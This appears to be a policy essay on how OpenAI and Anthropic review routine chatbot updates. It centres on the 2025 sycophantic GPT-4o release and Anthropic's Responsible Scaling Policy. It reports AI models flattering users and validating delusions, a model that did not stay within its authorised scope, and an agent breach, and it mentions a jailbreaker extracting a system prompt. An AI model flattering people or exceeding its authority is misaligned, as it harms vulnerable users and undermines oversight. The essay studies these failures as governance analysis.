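According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the April update, and OpenAI narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that, in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one of these versions, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A team member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The same team had helped make ChatGPT warmer and less cautious over the years, so it was not opposed to warmth in general.

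The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. The reporters place this before the decision to launch.

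Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding, but they suggest different failures. If testers had only a vague sense of unease, OpenAI needed better ways to turn impressions into something it could investigate. If they had already identified the problem, they lacked a score to set against the A/B results. The Times version comes from several employees, some of them anonymous, and OpenAI had an interest in making the warning seem weak. However, the employees were speaking months later, after the problem was known, and people often remember their doubts as clearer than they were.

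OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

Lambert's explanation for the decision is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check before a release, and many of them suggested that the new model was better. New models often feel strange to testers, and it can be hard to tell what is wrong, if anything. He cites Claude 3.7, which many programmers considered worse than its predecessor, although its problems were minor. If one person's unease could always stop a release, a developer would probably hold back many good updates. Outsiders learned about this objection because the update failed. Nobody writes a post-mortem when testers object and the update turns out fine,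 so one case can't show how often such hunches are right.

Still, OpenAI's own description of the vibe check is a strong argument against the decision. The company used these checks to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so the testers' view should matter precisely when it conflicts with the metrics. If good metrics are enough to dismiss the testers' objection, the vibe check can only confirm what the other tests have already found. Willison thought that letting the metrics overrule the testers was the biggest mistake of the episode. In an article reprinted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*, a journalist asked why a company would employ expert testers if it did not give their views more weight than the crowd's. He asked Altman, who had not replied when the article appeared.

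OpenAI could also have delayed HH instead of launching or cancelling it. Staff could then have compared its answers to, say, a few hundred bad ideas with the previous version's, which would have let the testers check their impression. The Times reported that work on sycophancy tests was already under way.

Commercial pressure may have influenced how OpenAI weighed the evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that the company looks at return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Lambert, who had talked to people training models' behaviour at several companies, wrote that user retention was not "remotely on their radar" and rejected the theory that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. The two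 reports may describe different staff. Engineers could have trained the model without thinking about retention, and managers could then have chosen the version that brought people back.

### Who made the decision

OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model", which could refer to a product team, senior executives or a formal launch committee. The Times reporters name Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the April update, but they don't say who gave it final approval. They write only that "performance metrics won out over vibes". They had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so the missing name might mean that their sources disagreed, did not know or would not tell them.

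The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* is more definite, stating that management approved the release despite the team's concerns. It summarizes the Times investigation, which does not contain this claim. The claim may well be true, since someone with authority must have approved the launch or allowed it to go ahead, but the article isn't independent evidence of who did.

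Joanne Jang, who led the Model Behavior team, answered questions on Reddit shortly after the rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that she called the flattery unintentional and acknowledged that giving too much weight to short-term feedback had been a mistake. She was well placed to explain who had overruled her team, but the article's account of the session includes no such explanation.

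OpenAI's silence about the Safety Advisory Group most likely means that the group never saw the update, since the Preparedness Framework is narrow in scope. But the group might have cleared the update for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI might have left this out because it was irrelevant to flattery. Individual members could also have taken part in the decision through their ordinary jobs.

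The evidence about how OpenAI reviewed behaviour is firmer. OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. So even if the Safety Advisory Group had looked at HH for other reasons, OpenAI had no comparably formal process for deciding what to do about the testers' complaint. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block future launches.

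According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on several subjects, including sycophancy and user retention. Those records could show who approved HH and what that person knew about the testers' concerns, if OpenAI wrote it down and the states make it public.

### The Sunday-night fix

OpenAI began releasing HH, the GPT-4o update, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that by Saturday he had conceded that ChatGPT "glazes too much" (slang for flattery) and promised a fix.

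Users quickly found absurd examples of the model's flattery. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat reported that the model suggested a user invest $30,000 in a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift, and that it praised the clarity of someone pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model could also fuel a user's anger or encourage impulsive actions.

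Staff monitored feedback for two days before concluding on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. They first responded by changing the system prompt late that evening, which was itself a routine update. OpenAI mentions no A/B test, vibe check or committee review of the new wording, and there was little time for any of them, though the company may have tested the prompt informally.

Speed was useful here because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and requiring a committee to approve every prompt edit in advance would have left more of them talking to the sycophantic version for longer. But a prompt edit can also introduce a problem. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had originally launched the update with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, using text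 that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt contained an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences.

Unlike McLaughlin, OpenAI later attributed the sycophancy to training and treated the prompt only as a way to reduce it. Lambert points out that OpenAI had changed both the model and the prompt. OpenAI hasn't said how much each change contributed. Jang told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt to control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully, which helps explain why OpenAI fully rolled back the update the day after it changed the prompt.

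By late Tuesday, all users were back on an earlier version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI described that version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the late-March update, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI did not want to go further back because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

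GG seemed restrained compared with HH, though Altman considered both too flattering. Earlier warnings had come in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say whether those who approved HH knew about the emails.

GG remained the default after the rollback, and the harm the reporters describe was not confined to the few days when HH was in use. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths, but they did not attribute these cases to a particular version. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. The company cited declining traffic, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal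 report that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

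## What OpenAI changed for later updates

OpenAI now tests ChatGPT updates for more kinds of behaviour than it did in April 2025. It has also published results in which some new versions did worse than the ones they replaced, and it launched those versions anyway. These publications still don't make clear who approves a model's behaviour, and they describe no case in which testers' impressions stopped a launch.

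### The promises of May 2025

In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI made four commitments that outsiders can at least partly check:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, weighing testers' impressions as well as numerical results.
- It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a qualitative signal and the A/B tests looked good.
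- In some cases, it would let volunteers try an update in an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give interactive testing more weight in final decisions.

OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals. Under that policy, it would have blocked the April update, which it released because it gave more weight to good A/B results than to testers' unease. OpenAI made no exception for minor changes, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". But it did not say whether an edit to the system prompt counts as a launch, or who would approve launches.

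Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether OpenAI announced a change. But if OpenAI cancelled an update after a vibe check, users would never receive it and the public log would probably not include it. The lack of known examples is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI has broken that promise.

### The "warmer" GPT-5 and the October addendum

In August 2025 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5 because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes a post on X in which OpenAI called the changes subtle and gave "Good question" and "Great start" as examples of the new tone. The company also said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality.

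OpenAI announced a subtle change and had tested it for sycophancy, the problem that had embarrassed the company in April. But the quoted post does not give scores, describe the tests or list known limitations. OpenAI had reported sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card earlier in the same month as the post, so it presumably could have published a comparison.

In its October addendum, OpenAI compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant with the 3 October update, which it had trained to respond better to people in distress. The August version probably included the warmer personality, although OpenAI does not mention that adjustment in the addendum. Another language model graded the answers, and each version's score was the share of its answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

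On a test of emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, the score rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. On a test involving signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, it rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models had not handled well, so the August model was likely to score low. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary conversations, and the improvement may look larger than it would on a random sample.

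Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the August version, and the company ran them on it only afterward. The statement that sycophancy had not risen could therefore be accurate without covering how the model treated a user who was becoming delusional. That version remained the default for seven weeks.

OpenAI also published some declines. Scores improved in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content, but the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI did not mention these declines in its short log entry of 3 October. It wrote there that GPT-5 Instant now handled sensitive conversations as well as the slower GPT-5 Thinking, so ChatGPT would start routing some of them to Instant.

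### GPT-5.1

OpenAI published its next set of results, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), on 12 November, the day it announced the update and began releasing it. The company promoted the new model as warmer and more conversational. By then OpenAI had made mental health and emotional reliance part of the standard tests in its "pre-deployment safety review", which is the clearest evidence that it had changed its process since April.

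OpenAI measured these behaviours in offline tests and in A/B tests with real users. The offline tests used very long, difficult conversations, typically with bad answers from older models inserted in the earlier turns. In the A/B tests, OpenAI estimated how often the new models gave undesirable answers. These estimates reflect ordinary use better, but they have wide error bars because such answers are rare and the trials were small.

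In offline tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version. In online data, it appeared slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in either difference. GPT-5.1 Thinking got slightly worse on emotional reliance in offline tests, while the online data showed an improvement with high confidence.

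OpenAI launched both models and promised to investigate further. This does not clearly break its May 2025 promise to consider behavioural problems as blocking a launch, because the company did not specify how large a problem had to be. It may be reasonable to accept a small decline in exchange for other improvements. But the decline on emotional reliance, which both methods suggested for Instant, is a natural concern with a warmer chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the concern but did not explain why it was too small to delay the release.

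GPT-5.1 also went through some checks under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI continued to treat it as High for biological and chemical risks. Tests on nearly finished versions suggested that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High for cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. An update advertised partly for its warmth can therefore receive severe-risk testing. However, OpenAI attributes these judgments only to "we" and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group.

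### The updates of 2026

OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce changes. Its log even includes the March 2026 revision that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers. It has a much weaker record of disclosing known limitations. In June 2025, a month after the promise, its entry for an update to ChatGPT's voice mode listed unexpected changes in pitch and stray sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music under the heading "Known Limitations". The 2026 entries for tone changes on 22 January, 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May have no such section and report no test scores.

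The January change, an edit to the system prompt, closely resembles the prompt version of the warmer update in the test case. In its log entry, OpenAI described the intended effect but did not mention testing. In the March entry, it described tone and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". Such problems are a good reason to have people talk to the model before launch, but OpenAI did not say in the entry whether anyone did.

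OpenAI later published some test results for the May and June updates as comparison figures in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the 6 August update. The table gives the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies. The last three rows come from long simulated conversations in which an adversarial user responds to what the model writes.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May | Update of 28 May | Update of 24 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 August |
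|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Mental health | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

These updates changed more than their log entries suggested. OpenAI presented the May update as a style improvement that made responses easier to read and reduced bullet points, yet compliance on sexual content rose by 15 percentage points. The June entry focuses on advice, planning and shopping, but the score for self-harm rose by more than 11 points. OpenAI may have added safety training to both updates without mentioning it. The tests consist of hard cases, their scores vary somewhat between runs, and OpenAI did not report whether these differences were statistically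 significant. Still, someone using the log to decide which updates needed a safety review could easily have dismissed both as cosmetic.

The August update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, for Plus and Pro subscribers, and GPT-5.6 Luna, for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised more focused answers and a more consistent tone. The company kept the earlier version of Sol in its coding and work products, so two different models now had the same name and only the month of release distinguished them.

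In the simulated self-harm conversations, 9.9% of Sol's messages broke policy, compared with 3.3% for the June update. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference was statistically significant and reported that Sol also did worse on gore and sexual content. It launched Sol on the grounds that online trials had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. For sexual content, it relied on an additional filter outside the model. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the offline and online results disagreed.

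The decision somewhat resembles the one in April 2025, since OpenAI again gave favourable results from live users more weight than a warning from another source. The live evidence was better in August because OpenAI looked for harmful answers, whereas the April A/B tests measured whether people liked the answers. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that this kind of measurement is imprecise when harmful answers are rare. A small trial could miss a real increase in harmful answers, and OpenAI did not publish the number of users or the margin of error for August.

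Surprisingly, the system card for the new Sol has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI claimed that the model "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", which amounts to a claim that it is less sycophantic. The company reported that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts, but it gave no figure for unwanted agreement. OpenAI may still run the tests it promised in May 2025, but outsiders cannot tell from this card whether flattery increased.

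The August update also received substantial testing under the Preparedness Framework. Both models exceeded the indicative threshold in three of the four biological tests for the High level, and OpenAI kept the High designations for biology and cybersecurity. It did not repeat the self-improvement tests, because Sol's general abilities were similar to those of the July version. OpenAI says "the evaluation team" decided to skip a biological test that could not have changed the outcome. Under the framework, capability findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, so the group probably considered the update's ability to help with pathogens and hacking rather than its tone.

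OpenAI changed the default models again on 7 October 2026. *Safety*, the company's index of safety posts, lists a publication about that update with the same date, and another about GPT-6.1 Terra on the day of its release later that month. OpenAI may now normally publish safety documents on the day it replaces a model. The log entries for changes of tone suggest that it does not always do this for smaller updates.

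The entries and system cards for these updates show little sign of the opt-in alpha phase. The nearest equivalent was in November 2025, when OpenAI gave business and education customers a temporary early-access switch for GPT-5.1 and kept the older GPT-5 models available to paying users for three months. These measures let people compare the versions, but only after the launch had begun. OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so it could skip one for all of these updates without breaking that promise.

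### Who approves a model's behaviour

TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had moved Model Behavior, the team of about 14 researchers that objected to the April update, into the larger Post Training team. Joanne Jang, Model Behavior's founding leader, left to start a new research group inside the company. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained in a memo to staff that he wanted the work on behaviour to be closer to model development.

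The move could make the behaviour researchers' objections either more effective or less. Researchers who dislike a model's manner now work alongside the people who can retrain it, so they may be able to fix a problem before a candidate is finished. But they also report to the leader of the team that produced the candidate, who has an interest in releasing it. OpenAI announced no veto for the behaviour researchers as part of the reorganisation.

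In October 2025, OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight outside specialists in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology. The council advises OpenAI on what healthy use of AI looks like, and OpenAI stated that it remained responsible for its own decisions. The council can influence a model by helping to define good behaviour, but it does not approve updates. OpenAI also does not describe the mental health experts who helped with the October 2025 update as having had a vote on its release.

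OpenAI has a "pre-deployment safety review" that covers some of the behaviour it missed in April 2025. Its leadership makes the final decision on releases that the Preparedness Framework covers. For changes of tone outside the framework, OpenAI promised explicit approval but has not made clear whether the head of ChatGPT, the head of safety, a research leader or a committee gives it. The company may well have an internal rule, but without knowing it, outsiders can't tell whether the person who approves an update's behaviour is also responsible for getting it released.

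### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a much larger release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This makes it harder to argue that OpenAI would never block a launch because of a model's behaviour.

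The Astra case is weak evidence about routine updates, though. Astra was a flagship, and the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, so the review did not depend on anyone noticing that Astra needed one. An AI agent that exceeds its authority can also break into other people's systems, as OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face breach that summer. A slightly ingratiating chatbot would cause less alarm. The tests also appear to have found a specific failure, whereas testers of a new personality may have only an impression that something is wrong.

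A cancelled flagship becomes news because journalists and customers are expecting it, but hardly anyone would notice if OpenAI abandoned a minor revision of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI could therefore be blocking many small updates or none, and the releases that followed the Astra decision do not show which is true. GPT-6.1 Sol began reaching ChatGPT's work and coding products on 29 September, and the chat models changed a week later, so the decision did not stop OpenAI from releasing related models.

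### Whether reviewing every update is worth the cost

OpenAI corrected the April update quickly. The argument against more review is that if the company can reverse a bad update within days, it does better to watch users' reactions closely than to delay every good update in the hope of catching a rare bad one. OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems of tone and style, and that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice.

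OpenAI announced nine changes to ChatGPT's main chat models between 22 January and 7 October 2026, counting both new default models and revisions. If each had waited two weeks for committee review, users would have spent 18 of those 37 weeks with an older version than necessary. Staff might respond to such delays by combining more changes into each release, which would make faults like the one in April 2025 harder to trace.

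An older version can also be the more dangerous one. The October 2025 update greatly improved the answers to people showing signs of psychosis, and the June 2026 update did much better on self-harm. Delaying either update by two weeks would have left vulnerable people with the weaker model. This is probably the best argument against a slow review, because the delay itself can make users less safe.

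The April rollback ended the conspicuous failure within days but left a milder form of the same problem in place for months. OpenAI returned to a version that Altman also considered too flattering, and GPT-4o stayed available to at least some users until February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it, and that it had been central to lawsuits over self-harm and delusions.

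The April fault was also unusually easy to notice. A model that gradually encourages dependence may produce few complaints, because the people affected often like it. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 did badly on the mental health test, but OpenAI did not have that test until October. Relying on a quick rollback works only if someone recognises the problem quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) argued that small improvements make a big difference because hundreds of millions of people rely on the model, and the same must be true of small faults that go unnoticed.

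Review need not take two weeks, either. Once OpenAI has built an automated test, running it on another version takes relatively little work, and the company already does this for many updates. It could sensibly give every update the automated tests and a short session with experienced testers, and delay only those that show a significant decline or draw a persistent objection. Urgent repairs, such as the Sunday-night prompt change, could go out immediately and be reviewed afterwards.

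Extra review may not change any decisions. OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 and the August 2026 update despite having evidence of declines beforehand. Both choices may have been right, given the uncertainty and the improvements elsewhere. But if only a disastrous result would delay an update, more testing mostly produces better documentation. OpenAI has not published how large a decline it will accept or how often its reviewers send an update back, and outsiders would need to know both to judge whether review is worthwhile.

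## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power over releases than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises that company's leadership. The officer makes decisions jointly with Anthropic's chief executive. But their joint decisions concern catastrophic risk, and a routine update to Claude would usually reach them late or not at all. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules called for a full assessment after a fourfold improvement or six months of further work on its models. The company now reports every few months on the models in public use on a particular date, so its reports can miss an update that is in use for only a few days.

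### The officer and the chief executive

The officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves "relevant" decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the policy has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible violations, proposes changes to the policy, and decides how to interpret it.

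Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of severe risks, and colleagues look for gaps in the reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then jointly make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. Since both must approve the report, either could presumably hold it up, though an officer who did so would be opposing the head of the company that employs them.

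Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy, learn of the decision after the report is approved. In 2025 Anthropic promised to inform them before going ahead. They now have to approve a Risk Report themselves only if the decision to proceed relies in major part on "marginal risk", the argument that a company's own models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create.

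### The trigger in the 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, had a much more specific rule for deciding which models needed a full assessment. Staff first carried out a preliminary assessment of new and existing models "as needed". They were looking for models that were "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

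- The model showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing more ability out of a model had accumulated.

If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary". The officer could still order a full assessment, and Anthropic did not restrict this power.

Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much each round of fine-tuning added. The rule was crude, but it caught gradual change, since Anthropic compared each update with the last model it had fully assessed. If every update raised effective compute by 20%, five updates would multiply it by about 2.5, and the eighth would bring the total increase to more than fourfold. With an update every 60 days, the six-month limit would have required an assessment before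 the fourth update.

The interval was originally three months. Anthropic extended it to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. In the policy's change log, Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. A fixed deadline makes even a seemingly trivial delay like this one easy to recognise.

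### The warmer update at day 60 and day 190

Under the 2025 rules, the warmer update from the test case would not have needed a full assessment on day 60. Its effective compute was 1.2 times that of the last fully assessed model, well below the fourfold threshold, and about four months remained before elapsed time alone would have required an assessment. Once Anthropic had made that comparison, the policy would have allowed it to release the update without further testing.

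The two testers who thought the update felt wrong could still have tried to persuade the officer to order an assessment, but it would not have addressed their complaint. Version 2.2 set thresholds for two kinds of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. Staff also tested versions without the safety training that might hide a model's full abilities, and those versions might not have had the tone that bothered the testers.

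On day 190, the same update would have required a full assessment, however small the improvement, because more than six months had passed. Staff would have had to identify the most likely ways of misusing the model, test whether it had the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker could not get useful help from it, and forecast how much its results might improve before the next round. They would then have put the findings in a Capability Report for the chief executive and the officer.

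Anthropic aimed to finish this work within about a month of reaching the trigger, or by about day 213 in this case. It isn't clear whether an update to an existing chatbot had to wait for the result. Anthropic would deploy a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds, which suggests that updates had to wait. But the company could have relied on the previous assessment while the new one was under way.

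The six-month period would have kept running if Anthropic had produced the same warmth with a system prompt, because Anthropic counted better prompting among the improvements that accumulate over that time. The period applied to all the work on its models and did not depend on any single update, which was the 2025 policy's main advantage for routine changes. The policy's main weakness was that its commitments left out persuasion, so an extremely flattering model could have passed every test on day 190. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it.

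### Risk Reports in place of triggers

Anthropic dropped the fourfold and six-month triggers on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

Later changes were to a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists Anthropic's safety goals. On 19 October, Anthropic removed a goal on testing its own safeguards because it had met that goal, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. More changes to the policy itself may follow. Elbadil, an Arabic-language news site, reported that Anthropic's amended stock-market filing mentions possible updates to keep humans in control of frontier model development.

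A Risk Report covers every model in public use on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers some internal models, if they could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) For each model, Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

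For the warmer update, the new system is stricter than the old one in one way. On day 60, the 2025 policy would have required no further testing. Under the new system, the next Risk Report covers the update if people are still using it on the coverage date, even though it is only a slight improvement. But the report may appear months after the update, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together.

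The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* runs to more than 60 pages and concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on Anthropic's other models takes up about one page. That may be sensible, since a more capable model can do more damage, but it means a report could formally cover an update to an ordinary chatbot without analyzing it separately.

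Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Claude Mythos Preview clearly met this standard, and Anthropic issued a separate risk report for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, calls the model the company's most capable frontier model to date and describes a "striking leap" in its scores.

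The warmer update would probably not need a separate analysis, although Anthropic does not define "significantly". Anthropic compares a new model with the best model it has already analysed, which may be far more capable than the chatbot being updated. A cheaper Claude model could therefore improve greatly without the policy requiring a separate analysis, as long as it was still weaker than Mythos 5.

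### An update that lasts four days

Anthropic can release and retire an update between two Risk Reports. The August report had a coverage date of 15 July, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported its publication on 14 August. The following timeline adds a hypothetical September update and shows when the next report could appear.

| Date | Event |
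|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Coverage date of the August Risk Report |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic publishes the report |
| 7 September 2026 | Anthropic releases the hypothetical update |
| 11 September 2026 | Anthropic withdraws the update after four days |
| 15 October 2026 | Earliest possible coverage date for the next report |
| 14 November 2026 | Earliest publication date, three months after the previous report |
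| 14 February 2027 | Latest publication date, six months after the previous report |

Nobody is using the update on either coverage date, so Anthropic does not have to include it in either report. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted about as long as this one.

The coverage dates in this example are at least three months apart, but they would be seven months apart if Anthropic published the next report on the last permitted day and chose that day as its coverage date. An update could be in use for most of that time and still not appear, as long as Anthropic replaced it before the second date.

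A system prompt instruction that shortened Claude Code's answers was in place for four days in April 2026, between the February and August Risk Reports, so a report would have come far too late to help.

Anthropic might still have to mention a short-lived update, because it promises to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, including temporary lapses. If an update made Claude more willing to help with biological weapons, the company could have to discuss it even after withdrawing it. Excessive praise would hardly count as a lapse in safeguards against catastrophe. Anthropic also promises to review some decisions it made between reports to use models internally, but it makes no equivalent promise about public releases it has since withdrawn.

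Under version 3.0, a Risk Report covered all models in public use when it was published. Anthropic introduced the earlier coverage date in July 2026 so that staff would not have to incorporate very recent developments at short notice. A report could omit an update that lasted four days under either rule, but it can now also omit a lasting release that comes out in the month before publication. The August report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, for example, because Anthropic released it after 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like a long time.

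### What counts as a model or a relevant decision

Anthropic promises to cover all its publicly deployed "models" but does not define the word. The definition matters because developers sometimes release a new snapshot, a version of the model saved later in training, under an existing name. The new snapshot has different weights and can behave differently, so it would be natural to count it as a separate model. Anthropic could also reasonably treat it as a variant of a model already in the report, as long as it justified grouping the two.

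A new system prompt is much less likely to count, because it leaves the weights unchanged. An appendix to Anthropic's first Risk Report lists all Claude models by release date, which suggests that the company thinks of a model as something with its own release, though the appendix doesn't define the term. Under the 2025 policy, better prompting at least counted towards the six months. Version 3.4 has no equivalent period, so a prompt edit would matter mainly if it changed a safeguard or contributed to the risks in the next report.

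The officer's power to approve "relevant" deployment decisions is also open to interpretation. The officer approves them "based on our risk assessments"; in 2025 the wording was "based on capability and safeguard assessments". Both phrases suggest that an assessment comes first, so an update that does not call for one may not need the officer's approval.

A broader reading is possible because the officer also interprets the policy. An officer who was worried about an update could call the decision relevant and insist on approving it, but someone would first have to tell the officer about the update. Anthropic's log of policy developments up to May 2026 contains no example of an officer doing this. The log covers changes to the policy and a few lapses, so Anthropic might not record such a case there.

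An update can receive a formal assessment even when its version number changes only slightly. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that included an assessment of catastrophic risk. However, Anthropic described the models' overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released, so the card is weak evidence of how the company would handle an update that mainly changed Claude's tone.

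### A policy about catastrophic risk

Even if the warmer update reached the officer, the Responsible Scaling Policy would direct attention to much larger dangers than flattery. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, and its examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Version 3.4 sets out four thresholds, which cover AI systems that could:

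- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

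Of the thresholds, the one on sabotage comes closest to covering flattery. Anthropic recommends that developers collect evidence that their models lack "the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". A chatbot that routinely told people what they wanted to hear would weaken that evidence. But the evidence is meant to show that an AI system will not cause irreversible damage, and the officer could reasonably conclude that a flattering chatbot was very unlikely to do so.

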